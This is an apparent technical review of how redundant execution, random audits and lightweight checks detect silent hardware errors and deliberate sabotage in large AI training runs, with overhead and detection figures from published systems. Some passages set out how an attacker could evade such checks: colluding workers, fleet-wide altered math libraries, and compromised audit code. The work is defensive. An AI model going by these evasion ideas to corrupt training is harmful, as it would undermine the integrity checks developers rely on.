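# Redundant Execution and Random Audits in Large AI Training Runs: What They Cost and What They Catch

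## What recomputation checks, what it costs, and who the attacker is

Recomputation checks a computer's arithmetic by repeating some of it and comparing the results. In large AI training runs, it guards against chips that occasionally return a wrong number without raising an error, and against saboteurs who could use access to the machines or their software to produce wrong numbers on purpose. Either way, training continues and the mistake ends up in the finished model. A large run occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, so repeating all of it is expensive, but repeating too little may miss the sabotage.

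Recomputation checks whether a result follows from its recorded inputs, but not whether those inputs can be trusted. If someone adds poisoned text to the training data, an honest rerun will use the same text and produce the same numbers, so other defences have to protect the data.

### The training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts repeatedly. Each adjustment is a *training step*. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the AI company Hugging Face, divides the step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and produces predictions. The backward pass works through the model in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, a number that indicates which way and how strongly to change that parameter to reduce the prediction error, or *loss*. Finally, a procedure called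 the optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters. A batch in recent large runs holds roughly 4 to 60 million tokens (words or fragments of words).

That is too much for one GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic, so many *workers* share the step. A worker is a machine or group of machines. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each worker holds a copy of the model and processes its own slice of the batch. At the end of every step, the workers combine their gradients (Narayanan, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*), which keeps the copies identical. One worker's share of one training step is a *worker-step*, the smallest unit that an audit replays. Large runs also use pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers of the model on different machines and passes intermediate results from one machine to the next.

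Combining gradients spreads one worker's error to all the others. Suppose 1,000 workers average their gradients and one bit flips in one number on one worker. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, flipping exponent bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2^*j*, or 65,536 for *j* = 4. Averaging divides the error by 1,000, but the combined gradient for that parameter is still more than 60 times its proper size unless some safeguard caps it. Every worker then applies the same bad update. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, so the bad gradient continues to affect later updates. In pipeline parallelism, the error instead spreads through the downstream layers.

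### Errors that raise no alarm

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *silent data corruption* (SDC) from crashes, where the program stops, and from detected errors, where hardware or software detects the fault and halts the job. In SDC, the hardware miscalculates without leaving a trace and the application uses the result (Meta, 2025). SDC occurs in production training runs, and most of the measurements on recomputation come from engineers who were trying to catch it.

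The training loss, which engineers watch throughout a run, does not reliably reveal silent data corruption (SDC). In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of SDC, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. Healthy machines produced exactly the same results in this setup, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. In the worst case, the error in the gradients was 5.1% of the size of the true gradients. During pre-training, the loss curves were nearly identical while the parameters drifted steadily apart. One machine computed correctly until step 450 and then began to drift. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines performed about as well as the one fine-tuned on a healthy machine, but one had a loss spike near the end of training and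 scored zero on a question-answering test.

Where an error occurs matters as well as its size. Xia and colleagues injected bit flips into two small models of about 130 million parameters, corrupting 100,000 values in 1% of training steps. The most lasting forward-pass damage came largely from faults in the query and key calculations, which determine how much attention the model gives to each earlier token. Those faults barely changed the loss when they occurred. Faults in several other components caused larger jumps in the loss, which faded as training continued. Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds in a model a thousand times larger, but a saboteur could run the same experiment at that scale and use the results to choose a target.

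### Detecting an error, finding its source and undoing it

*Dual modular redundancy* (DMR) does every computation twice and compares the results. A mismatch shows that something went wrong but not which result is wrong, so DMR alone provides only *detection*. *Triple modular redundancy* (TMR) adds a third copy and takes the majority result, which identifies the wrong result and supplies the right one, as long as no two copies are wrong in the same way.

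*Attribution* means finding the machine responsible, and it can take far more work than noticing the fault. One method, used in ByteDance's ByteRobust system, divides the cluster into groups in two different ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and replays the same work in each group. The faulty machine is where a failing row crosses a failing column (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026). But a defective chip often gives the right answer the second time. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had triggered alarms, some defective GPUs failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

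A deliberate attacker makes attribution even harder, because a compromised machine can compute correctly whenever the attacker notices a test. The auditor then has to compare the original recorded result with a *replay* (a repetition from the recorded inputs) on a machine the attacker does not control. Retesting the suspect machine provides very little evidence.

*Correction* means undoing the harm. This takes little compute if the alarm comes at once. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the most recent step effectively limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After a late alarm, the operators have to go back to a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the full training state) that predates the corruption. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when a fault shows in the loss only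 about once in 10,000 steps, it has spoiled ten or more checkpoints by the time anyone sees it. Occasional audits have the same problem, because operators who find a mismatch at step 50,000 still don't know whether step 49,000 was clean.

### Compute overhead and throughput loss

Two measures of a check's overhead can differ greatly. *Compute overhead* is the extra arithmetic as a fraction of the unprotected run's arithmetic. *Throughput loss*, which is what the operator actually gives up, is the fraction by which the check reduces the amount of training done per hour on the same machines.

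Take a machine that computes for 70 minutes in every 100 and spends the other 30 waiting for data from other machines. Give it 30% more arithmetic, which is 21 minutes. If all of that fits into the waiting time, the job still takes 100 minutes and the throughput loss is zero. If the rest of the job has to stand still while the checks run, it takes 121 minutes, a loss of 17%. A machine that had never been idle would need 130 minutes where it used to need 100, and would lose 23%. The same sums for full duplication and triplication give:

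| Extra arithmetic | Machine never idle | Idle 30%, checks run outside the gaps | Idle 30%, checks fill the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% loss | 17% loss | 0% loss |
| 100% (everything twice) | 50% loss | 41% loss | 29% loss |
| 200% (everything three times) | 67% loss | 58% loss | 52% loss |

In the best case, this machine can absorb about 43% extra arithmetic (30 minutes on top of 70) before training slows at all.

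An idle share of 30% is realistic. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that communication took up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of the time in five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, though not all of that is idle time, because a GPU can sometimes compute while it communicates. *Hummingbird* (2026), which covers both training and running finished models, reports that gaps caused by communication between GPUs typically take more than 20%, or even 30%, of GPU time. *SpareTrain* (2026), whose test clusters had at most 32 GPUs, gives the highest figures, with communication and pipeline gaps adding up to about 68% of a training step for Mistral-Large and 77% for Llama-4-Scout.

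Ordinary training already repeats some arithmetic. To save memory, machines discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass, so a checker can compare the two computations with little overhead.

However, idle gaps may be too short for a given check, and the data needed for a delayed check has to stay in memory until the check runs. Lei and colleagues warn that replays can build up a backlog and slow some machines, which then hold up all the others. Engineers also try to remove idle time, because it wastes expensive hardware. A scheme that barely slows training on a badly tuned cluster will slow it more once someone tunes the cluster, so a throughput figure applies only to the system it was measured on.

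### Three attackers and a random fault

What a given amount of recomputation buys depends on what the attacker controls. Three cases matter in what follows.

The *few-worker attacker* controls a minority of the workers and nothing else. Computer scientists call a worker *Byzantine* if it may send any result, including one chosen to do harm. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studies this attacker in training spread across strangers' machines. It assumes that fewer than half the workers at each pipeline stage are malicious, that honest workers handle the first and last layers, and that trusted "verifier" nodes sit between the stages. The malicious workers send constants, random noise, results with flipped signs, results from earlier steps or, most subtly, values just inside the normal statistical range. Repeating the work on an honest machine exposes any of these, provided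 that honest machines reproduce each other's results.

The *fleet-wide attacker* controls software that runs on every machine, such as the mathematics library, the compiler or the training framework. The malware fast16 is a precedent for sabotaged arithmetic. A second machine with the same altered library returns the same wrong answer, so the comparison passes. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*. Xia and colleagues recompute part of each step on the assumption that a fault will not affect both executions identically. That assumption is reasonable for a transient hardware error, but it does not hold against an attacker who has rewritten the multiplication routine on every machine.

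The *checker attacker* has all of that and also controls the code that selects steps for replay, repeats them, compares the results or reports the outcome. This attacker can report a match even when the results differ, or learn which steps the audit will select and tamper only with the others. Repeating more steps inside the compromised system does not help, so some part of the check has to run where the attacker cannot reach it.

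All three are *adaptive*, meaning that they know the checking scheme and use that knowledge to choose when and how to act. Random hardware faults occur regardless of the scheme. The faults that Lei and colleagues found in production were erratic (one faulty GPU ran the same small training job 50 times and went wrong once), but they recurred on the same devices, so a check that missed a fault would get more chances to catch it. An attacker can corrupt a handful of steps and then stop for good. An attacker can also deliberately keep errors below an alarm threshold, which a fault would do only by luck.

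This limits what we can conclude about sabotage from the hardware literature. Its overhead figures still apply, since repeating a multiplication takes the same time whether the first result was wrong by accident or by design, but most of its detection rates don't. The main exception is recomputing every result on independent, honest machines and comparing the outputs exactly. This catches any difference, so it works as well against the few-worker attacker as against a fault.

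### How much to repeat

The question is how much the chance of catching an attacker rises for each percent of throughput that the operator of a training run gives up. The attacker knows the scheme but not the *draw*, the random choice of which steps to replay.

There are three main ways to choose what to recompute. The first is to compute every step two or three times. Park and colleagues run each operation twice and fit much of the second run into idle time. The second is to recompute only what looks wrong. In the AEGIS system of Lei and colleagues, lightweight tests flag suspicious calculations, and a replay shows whether they were wrong. The third is to replay a random sample of steps that the attacker cannot predict. The *audit rate* is the probability that any given step is replayed.

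Sampling has the least direct evidence from large runs. The closest work is on auditing outsourced fine-tuning, where a contractor further trains an existing model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks selected intervals of such a job, so its coverage is probabilistic. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), combines sampled recomputation with a protected area of the processor and was tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues suggest a similar check for hardware faults in large runs, in which a spare "shadow" worker picks one regular worker at each step, repeats its share and compares the gradients. With 1,000 workers, this would check a thousandth of the worker-steps and require about a thousandth more hardware.

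Dolatabadi and colleagues reject both full duplication and random sampling for their setting. They argue that duplication ties up half the machines, and that random sampling fails because some attacks can damage a model within a few steps, before an audit is likely to check any of those steps.

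## The case for computing every step two or three times

Full duplication uses half the machines to repeat work, but it can guarantee that the operator finds even a single alteration, which partial checks cannot. Suppose a run has 1,000 workers and lasts 100,000 steps, or 100 million worker-steps, and an attacker who controls one worker alters a single worker-step. If an independent, honest worker repeats every worker-step and the operator compares the results exactly, the operator is certain to find the alteration. Repeating a random 1% of worker-steps in the same way gives the operator a 1% chance of finding it.

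This certainty does not depend on how often the attacker acts. The operator also doesn't need to keep the checking schedule secret, because every step is checked. The check catches a bad gradient before it reaches the parameters, so the operator only has to recompute that one step.

### Two copies and three copies

To apply DMR to a worker-step, the operator gives two workers the same parameters, the same slice of the batch and the same random seed. Each worker computes a gradient, and the system compares the two gradients, or short fingerprints of them, before the optimizer runs. If they match, the system includes one gradient in the average and discards the other.

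If the two workers' gradients differ, the update has to wait. Running both workers again will usually resolve the disagreement if a temporary hardware error caused it, but a saboteur can send the same false gradient again, so a third worker has to repeat the computation.

TMR does that third computation in advance, so training continues without a pause. On machines that are never idle, this raises the throughput loss from DMR's 50% to 67%, which is a large increase just to avoid an occasional pause. If one step in 10,000 produces a mismatch, using DMR and running the third copy only for those steps adds about 0.01% of the unprotected run's arithmetic to that of DMR alone.

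### How many copies a given number of saboteurs requires

Two copies are enough only if at most one worker is compromised. Let *f* be the largest number of Byzantine workers the operator wants to withstand, and suppose they can coordinate.

Detecting a false gradient requires *f* + 1 copies of every share, where *f* is the maximum number of Byzantine workers. If only *f* workers compute a share, all of them may be Byzantine and send the same false gradient, which the operator cannot distinguish from a true one. With *f* + 1 copies, at least one comes from an honest worker, so a false gradient always causes a disagreement.

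Correction requires 2*f* + 1 copies. Suppose there are only 2*f* copies, and the *f* honest workers send *g* while the *f* Byzantine workers send *g′*. The operator would receive the same messages if *g′* were correct and the other *f* workers were Byzantine, so no rule for choosing between the two values can be right in both cases. With one more copy, at least *f* + 1 come from honest workers, and the majority is correct.

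Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, measure the overhead by computation efficiency, the number of gradients used in the update divided by the number computed. This efficiency is 1/(*f* + 1) for detection and 1/(2*f* + 1) for correction.

| Byzantine workers (*f*) | Copies to detect | Useful work | Copies to correct | Useful work |
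|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 (50%) | 3 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 (25%) | 7 | 1/7 (14%) |
| 10 | 11 | 1/11 (9%) | 21 | 1/21 (5%) |

Here *f* is the total number of compromised workers in the run, so the requirement grows as the attacker compromises more of them. If 1% of 1,000 workers are compromised, *f* is 10, and the operator must meet the requirement in the last row of the table.

Computing everything twice, with workers paired at random in every step, does not guarantee that an operator will catch a group of compromised workers. Ten compromised workers among 1,000 can form 45 different pairs, and each pair has a 1/999 chance of being matched in a given step. Two compromised workers therefore check each other about once in 22 steps. If they can recognise each other, they can compute honestly until they are matched and then send the same false gradient. A run of 100,000 steps will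 give them about 4,500 opportunities to do this.

More elaborate coding does not lower the bound for correction either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *DRACO* that any scheme that always recovers the exact sum of the gradients with *f* malicious workers present must compute each gradient at least 2*f* + 1 times on average. This holds even if the workers send mathematical combinations of their gradients instead of plain copies.

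DRACO achieves this minimum. Its simpler version divides the workers into groups of 2*f* + 1, and every worker in a group computes the same sum of gradients. A central server takes the majority result from each group and adds these results together. The guarantee holds even if the attackers have unlimited computing power, know the defence, have all the training data and work together. Because the server recovers the exact sum, the finished model is identical to one trained without any attack.

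Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 rented cloud machines plus a server, training the image-recognition network ResNet-152. At each step, five randomly chosen workers acted as attackers. In one version of the attack, they sent a large constant in place of their gradients. Protection against five attackers requires 11 copies of each gradient computation, which raised computing time per step from 1.64 to 20.81 seconds. The whole step only slightly more than doubled, from about 30 seconds to 68, because communication had taken up 28 of the original 30 seconds. Throughput fell by 56%. If arithmetic took up half of each step, 11 copies would make the step six times as long and cut throughput by 83%.

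The main alternative in 2018 was the geometric median, a kind of average that resists extreme values. It took about 254 seconds per step in the same test, most of it spent computing the median, and in some of the other experiments it never reached DRACO's accuracy. DRACO thus compared well with the methods of its time. Its timings are a poor guide to a modern language-model run, because they came from a cluster with slow connections and no GPUs, but the 2*f* + 1 bound still applies.

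### Adding copies only after a mismatch

DRACO does enough redundant computation to correct errors at every step, although most steps have none. Gupta and Vaidya's deterministic scheme does only enough to detect errors at every step, and adds the computation needed for correction when there is a dispute. A coordinating machine, the master, assigns each piece of data to *f* + 1 workers and compares the gradients they return. If the gradients all agree, the master uses them. Otherwise, it sends that data to *f* more workers, takes the majority of the resulting 2*f* + 1 gradients, and expels every worker that sent a false one. It then lowers *f* by the number expelled.

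With *f* = 3, the master starts with four copies of every gradient. When it first receives a false one, it requests three more copies, finds the correct value and expels the culprit. At most two saboteurs then remain, so three copies are enough. If the others are also caught, the number of copies falls to two and finally to one, which is ordinary training. Every dispute exposes at least one saboteur, so at most three steps need extra copies to settle a dispute, however long the run lasts.

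Gupta and Vaidya describe their scheme as twice as efficient as DRACO. With *f* saboteurs, the exact ratio is (2*f* + 1)/(*f* + 1). This is 1.5 for one saboteur and 1.75 for three, and it approaches 2 only when *f* is large. They note that no deterministic scheme can correct every error and keep its efficiency above 1/(*f* + 1) at every step.

Extra copies need not mean extra traffic to the master. In an example with three workers, one of them possibly Byzantine, each worker computes two of the three gradients *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ but sends a single combination of them:

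- worker 1 sends *c*₁ = *g*₁ + 2*g*₂
- worker 2 sends *c*₂ = −*g*₂ + *g*₃
- worker 3 sends *c*₃ = −*g*₁ − 2*g*₃

The master can compute the sum of all three gradients in three ways: *c*₁ + *c*₂, −(*c*₂ + *c*₃) and (*c*₁ − *c*₃)/2. If one worker alters its message, the three results no longer agree. The arithmetic doubles, but each worker still sends only one gradient-sized message.

This is about as good as recomputation gets against an attacker who controls only a few workers. A false gradient never enters the model, and the attacker loses at least one worker with each attempt. The scheme requires an honest master, and honest workers whose results match exactly. The full redundancy can continue even when nobody attacks. A compromised worker that computes correctly for the whole run keeps it in place, and so does the mere suspicion that one exists. Gupta and Vaidya saw this as the scheme's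 main drawback and proposed a second scheme that checks only randomly chosen steps.

### Replication against crashes

Some large runs may come to repeat their arithmetic to survive crashes rather than to catch wrong numbers. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the crash rate Meta reported for Llama 3, roughly one every three hours on 16,000 GPUs, and project one every five minutes on 600,000. If restarting the whole cluster takes an hour, such a run makes almost no progress. If several groups of machines can process each slice of the batch, the run can continue after losing a group.

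Withstanding *f* crashes requires assigning each slice to *f* + 1 machines, as does detecting *f* saboteurs. But a crashed machine sends nothing, and the system assumes that any result it receives is right, so it doesn't need to compare copies. SPARe therefore assigns up to 20 slices to each group, but stops the computation and combines the gradients as soon as every slice has one result. When groups fail, it reorders the work of the survivors. In simulations, SPARe did two to three times the ordinary amount of arithmetic on average, whereas conventional replication would have needed 20 times. It saves this work by skipping the copies that a check for sabotage would need.

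An operator who had already accepted that overhead could also use it to check some results. If 100 of 600 groups have failed, the remaining 500 produce 1,000 results in two rounds of work, 400 more than the 600 slices need. The operator could compare those 400 with the other results for the same slices, though SPARe has no such step.

### SpareTrain and the search for free arithmetic

SpareTrain (Park et al., 2026) has the lowest published overhead for duplicating every operation in language-model training. It targets accidental faults and runs both copies of each operation on the same GPU. The simple approach, which Park et al. call naive DMR, repeats every operation as soon as it finishes. SpareTrain gets the same coverage with less overhead by using second runs that training already performs and moving others into idle time.

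The first saving comes from *activation checkpointing*, the recomputation that training already does to save memory. In a segment of four operations, for example, the GPU keeps the segment's input and final output and discards everything in between. In the backward pass it reruns the first three operations, but ordinarily not the fourth, because it still has that output. Park and colleagues have it rerun the fourth as well and compare the new output with the stored one. This checks the whole segment with one additional operation, whereas naive DMR would add a second run of all four. If the last operation involves slow communication, repeating it can take longer than the reuse saves, so the system uses naive DMR for that segment.

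This leaves the gradient calculations, which training does only once. SpareTrain repeats them later, while the GPU is waiting for data from other machines. Their inputs and outputs have to stay in memory until then, so the system groups neighbouring operations and stores only the arrays that enter or leave each group. In Park and colleagues' example with four operations, this reduces the number of stored arrays from 14 to 8.

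A planner decides where each check goes. Before training, it profiles a few steps to learn how long each operation takes, how much memory it uses and where the idle gaps fall. It then proceeds in three phases:

1. It assigns every operation that training recomputes anyway to the first method.
2. For each block of the model, it picks one bundle to run during the long gaps in which pipeline stages exchange data. The bundle has to fit the spare memory and the spare time. In one example, a block has 6 units of memory and 5 of time to spare. A bundle needing 8 units of memory is too big and one needing 6 units of time is too slow, so the planner takes a smaller one that needs 5 and 4, although it saves less.
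3. It places the remaining operations one at a time through a queue. Say the memory can hold three waiting checks. Operations A and B are in the queue when a gap opens, and B fits it best, so B runs and A waits. Four more operations, C to F, then join the queue, which is now two over the limit. The planner takes out the two shortest, C and E, and has them repeated on the spot. At the next gap A and D run, and F waits.

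Mixture-of-experts models complicate the third phase because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The length of the gaps therefore changes from step to step, and the planner has to make these decisions during training. If a comparison fails on any GPU, the system recomputes the entire training step.

### What the measurements show

Park and colleagues ran SpareTrain on up to four servers with eight H200 GPUs each. They trained Llama-3-70B and Mistral-Large, which pass every token through the whole model, and Llama-4-Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each run had 80, 94 or 141 gigabytes of memory per GPU. They report 3–14% overhead compared with unprotected training, and throughput 12–35% higher than with naive DMR.

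Their token rates also show what naive DMR itself costs. Llama-3-70B with 94 gigabytes of memory and a batch size of 8 processed 346 tokens per second without protection, 226 with naive DMR and 299 with SpareTrain. Naive DMR therefore lost 35% of throughput and SpareTrain 14%, and SpareTrain was 32% faster than naive DMR. Both of SpareTrain's figures fall within the published ranges, the first at the very top. The same sums for all the settings give:

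| Model | Throughput loss, naive DMR | Throughput loss, SpareTrain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 25–35% | 1–14% |
| Mistral-Large | 24–28% | 4–14% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18–20% | 7–13% |

Naive DMR never halved throughput, because it doubles the arithmetic but not the communication. If arithmetic fills a fraction *c* of each step, doubling it lengthens the step from 1 to 1 + *c*, so throughput falls by *c*/(1 + *c*). In Park and colleagues' breakdown, arithmetic takes up 31.5% of a step for Mistral-Large and 20.8% for Llama-4-Scout. The formula predicts losses of 24% and 17%, close to the measured ones. By the same formula, the loss in the Llama-3-70B setting above implies that arithmetic filled about 53% of the step.

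Each technique's contribution depends on the model. For Mistral-Large with 80 gigabytes, Park and colleagues found that reusing the recomputation raised throughput by 11–17% over naive DMR. Adding the bundled checks brought the gain to 22–24%, and adding the one-by-one placement brought it to 23–29%.

### What the low overhead depends on

The smallest percentage losses come from slow runs. At a batch size of 8, the checks reduced Llama-3-70B's throughput by only 6% with 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14% with 94. But the smaller memory had forced Park and colleagues to spread the model over three pipeline stages instead of two, which lengthened the gaps between stages and cut throughput without checks from 346 to 227 tokens per second. The checks slowed this run less because its GPUs were already idle for more of the time.

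A rough calculation suggests that these runs were far from well tuned. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the rate of 346 tokens per second is for a single GPU, as its size suggests, each GPU in SpareTrain's baseline did about 145 trillion useful operations per second. That is little more than a third of the 400 trillion that Lee and colleagues, drawing on Meta's reports on training Llama 3, assume for the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200.

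Reusing recomputation would still help on a busier cluster. If the forward pass takes one unit of arithmetic, its recomputation takes another and the gradient calculations take two. Naive DMR repeats all four units, while SpareTrain repeats little more than the two for gradients, so it roughly halves the extra arithmetic. On a GPU that is never idle, the throughput loss would be about 33% instead of 50%. With 20% idle time, the loss would range from 17% if the checks fill every gap to 29% if none fit, compared with 44% for naive DMR. These are estimates, since nobody has published a test of SpareTrain on thousands of GPUs, and they assume that the run recomputes its whole forward pass. An operator with spare memory would recompute less, so SpareTrain would avoid less of the extra arithmetic.

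The other condition is that a second run on the same GPU can expose an error in the first. This assumption is mostly reasonable for accidental faults, since faults as erratic as those Lei and colleagues found would rarely affect both runs. It is less safe for the GPUs that failed on every replay in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which could make the same mistake twice. Park and colleagues measured speed and did not test detection on defective hardware. If an attacker holds the GPU, the second run provides no evidence, because the attacker can falsify both runs.

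To stop a saboteur, the second copy has to run on a different worker, which eliminates most of SpareTrain's savings. The recomputation in the backward pass happens on the machine that did the forward pass, so it cannot serve as an independent check. If a worker consists of many GPUs, the checking worker also has to repeat the communication among them, which naive DMR on a single GPU avoids. When Zheng and colleagues look for a faulty GPU, they split the cluster into two halves that process the same batch. Comparing fingerprints between the halves adds only 3% to the running time, but while the split lasts, half the cluster is repeating the other half's work. Full coverage against a single compromised worker therefore reduces throughput by close to 50%, while SpareTrain's 3–14% overhead covers only accidental errors.

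## The case for recomputing only what looks wrong

Hardware rarely miscalculates, so full duplication almost always confirms results that were already right. In 35 million GPU-hours of production training, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents of silent data corruption, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Operators would therefore rather run a test that takes little compute on every result and recompute only the results that fail.

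Recomputing only the results that fail a lightweight test can save a great deal of compute. Occasional false alarms do little harm, because recomputing shows that the original result was correct. But the scheme never recomputes a wrong result that passes the test, so it misses any error the test misses.

### Alarms from training statistics

The cheapest tests use figures about the step as a whole. Altenbernd and colleagues measure how much each step changes the parameters. They take the root mean square of the changes in each group of parameters, and call the largest of these values *R*. Corrupted gradients tend to make *R* jump from one step to the next. An alarm goes off if the jump exceeds

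μ / (α√Δ*G*)

Here μ is the average jump during the warm-up phase at the start of training, α sets the sensitivity, and Δ*G* is the rise in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) since the previous step. With the chosen value of α = 0.05, a rise of 1 in the norm puts the threshold at 20 times the average jump, and a rise of 100 lowers it to twice the average. A norm that is infinite or not a number also triggers the alarm.

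When the detector raises an alarm, the machine recomputes the step. Altenbernd and colleagues tested this on a single GPU. Injected faults raised the final loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputation brought it back to 3.26. The researchers switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second result was always right. The detector slowed training by about 1% at most.

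On a large cluster, engineers also have to find the faulty machine. SDCHunter, the system Zheng and colleagues built at ByteDance, starts after a visible anomaly such as a crash or a loss spike. It replays training from the latest checkpoint on each half of the cluster and compares the results. Replaying fewer than 100 steps is enough to isolate a suspect group of machines, and training resumes without that group within an hour. SDCHunter then replays the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, compares the two layer by layer, and traces the first difference to a single GPU. It has found 40 defective GPUs this way.

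The weak point is the initial alarm. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults, alarms based on the loss caught 16% of them and alarms based on the gradient norm caught 17%, both after more than 100 steps on average. SDCHunter's comparison caught 91%, after three steps on average, but in production it starts only once something else has raised an alarm. SDCHunter also found every GPU in a set of real cases that engineers had confirmed as defective, but that set cannot include faults that nobody noticed.

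### Repeating the most fragile calculations

Alarms based on the loss are likely to miss faults in the query and key calculations, so Xia and colleagues run this part of the forward pass twice in every layer. Their system, TrainSDC, reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint and compares the fingerprints.

A test that takes less compute, the *residual gain guard*, covers the rest of the forward pass. Each layer of a model adds its output to a running signal. The guard measures how much the size of this signal changes on each worker and compares the change with the median for the other workers. All the workers hold the same parameters, so an outlier has probably miscalculated. To save time, the guard monitors only four layers of each model. If either test raises an alarm, TrainSDC discards the gradients and recomputes them before the parameters change.

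TrainSDC has no comparable test for the backward pass. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing the gradients and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. The update stays the same, but while the gradients are scaled, their exponents lie in a range where a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it.

Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on six GPUs. It slowed training by 1.65% for Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% for Qwen3-0.6B. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended within 0.001 of the fault-free loss. At the chosen threshold, the guard alone caught 41 of 48 such faults in Llama and 32 of 48 in Qwen. When each fault corrupted only ten values, it caught 17 in Llama and 7 in Qwen. Many of the faults it missed evidently did little harm, so missing them is acceptable when faults are accidental.

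### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which a machine can check without repeating it. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, illustrate it with these matrices:

```
A = [ 2  3 ]     B = [ 1  -6 ]     AB = [ 5  6 ]
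    [ 3  4 ]         [ 1   6 ]          [ 7  6 ]
```

Let **1** stand for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. The check compares (*AB*)**1** with *A*(*B***1**), which should be equal:

- The rows of *AB* sum to 11 and 13.
- The rows of *B* sum to −5 and 7. Multiplying *A* by these two numbers gives 2 × (−5) + 3 × 7 = 11 and 3 × (−5) + 4 × 7 = 13.

If a fault turns the 5 in *AB* into a 9, the first row sums to 15 instead of 11, and the check fails. For *n* × *n* matrices, the check takes on the order of *n*² operations, compared with *n*³ for repeating the multiplication.

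The two sides rarely agree exactly, because computers round their results, so the checker has to allow some difference. The standard formula for this tolerance fails at low precision. It is valid only when the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. Khosla (2026) points out in *Calibrating the Checksum* that this product is about 32 for bfloat16 and sums of 4,096 terms.

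Khosla instead set the tolerance from measurements, using about 80 million row checks on correct multiplications to estimate a threshold that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. At that threshold, the checksum caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits. It caught none of 600 test cases with flips in the three lowest bits, where a flip changes a number by roughly 0.4% to 3%.

Ma and colleagues had already tried the checksum on their 15 faulty machines in float32, a 32-bit format in which the standard formula works. It missed 14 of them. Ma's team thought the errors were too small to distinguish from rounding error, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues suspect the faults lay outside the matrix multiplications.

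Much of the rounding error arises at the end of the calculation, because GPUs typically add up the products in float32 and round to bfloat16 only when they store the result. According to *V-ABFT* (2026), a check made before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check made afterward can.

### AEGIS

AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has the most production evidence of any system that replays only suspicious results. Its *sensor* runs three main tests during training, and its *verifier* replays the suspicious results later.

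The first is the matrix checksum, which AEGIS computes from the float32 values before the GPU rounds them to bfloat16. Lei and colleagues injected errors about as large as the typical float32 checksum difference. The float32 checksum caught 98% of them, and a checksum of the stored bfloat16 results caught none. The bfloat16 checksum didn't catch all the errors until they were about 10,000 times larger.

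The second test covers attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights for each token form a row of a matrix *P*. The backward pass computes one gradient, *dV*, from another, *dO*, as *dV* = *P*ᵀ*dO*. Because each row of *P* sums to 1, each column of *dV* must have the same sum as the matching column of *dO*. An error in the weights usually breaks this equality, so one comparison checks several of the calculations inside attention.

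The third test uses the arithmetic that training already repeats to save memory. AEGIS combines all the bits of an output into a short fingerprint, once in the forward pass and again when the GPU recomputes the output. The two results should agree bit for bit, so this test needs no tolerance. It also covers operations without a checksum. An error early in a recomputed chain carries through to the end, so AEGIS fingerprints only the last output.

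When a checksum looks wrong, the GPU can recompute part of the multiplication instead of all of it. In the forward pass, AEGIS saves only the row of *A* with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of the result, since *B* holds model parameters that stay in memory anyway. The verifier recomputes the result row while the GPU is waiting for other machines and compares it with the saved one bit by bit. Any remaining checks run in a short slot at the end of each training step. To limit the number of recomputations, AEGIS raises the tolerance after an alarm, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a quiet period.

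The 18 incidents involved 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of them caused a visible failure. Fingerprints caught 12 of the incidents, and checksums, together with a separate warning for extreme checksum differences between workers, caught the other six. In one case, a single bit of a stored number changed between the forward and backward passes. The memory's error correction missed the change, but a fingerprint mismatch revealed it. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. Other checks found only one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, and its error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

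Lei and colleagues also ran AEGIS ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. It detected all eight, while the GPU vendor's diagnostics detected two. None of AEGIS's individual tests caught all eight, so the system needs several.

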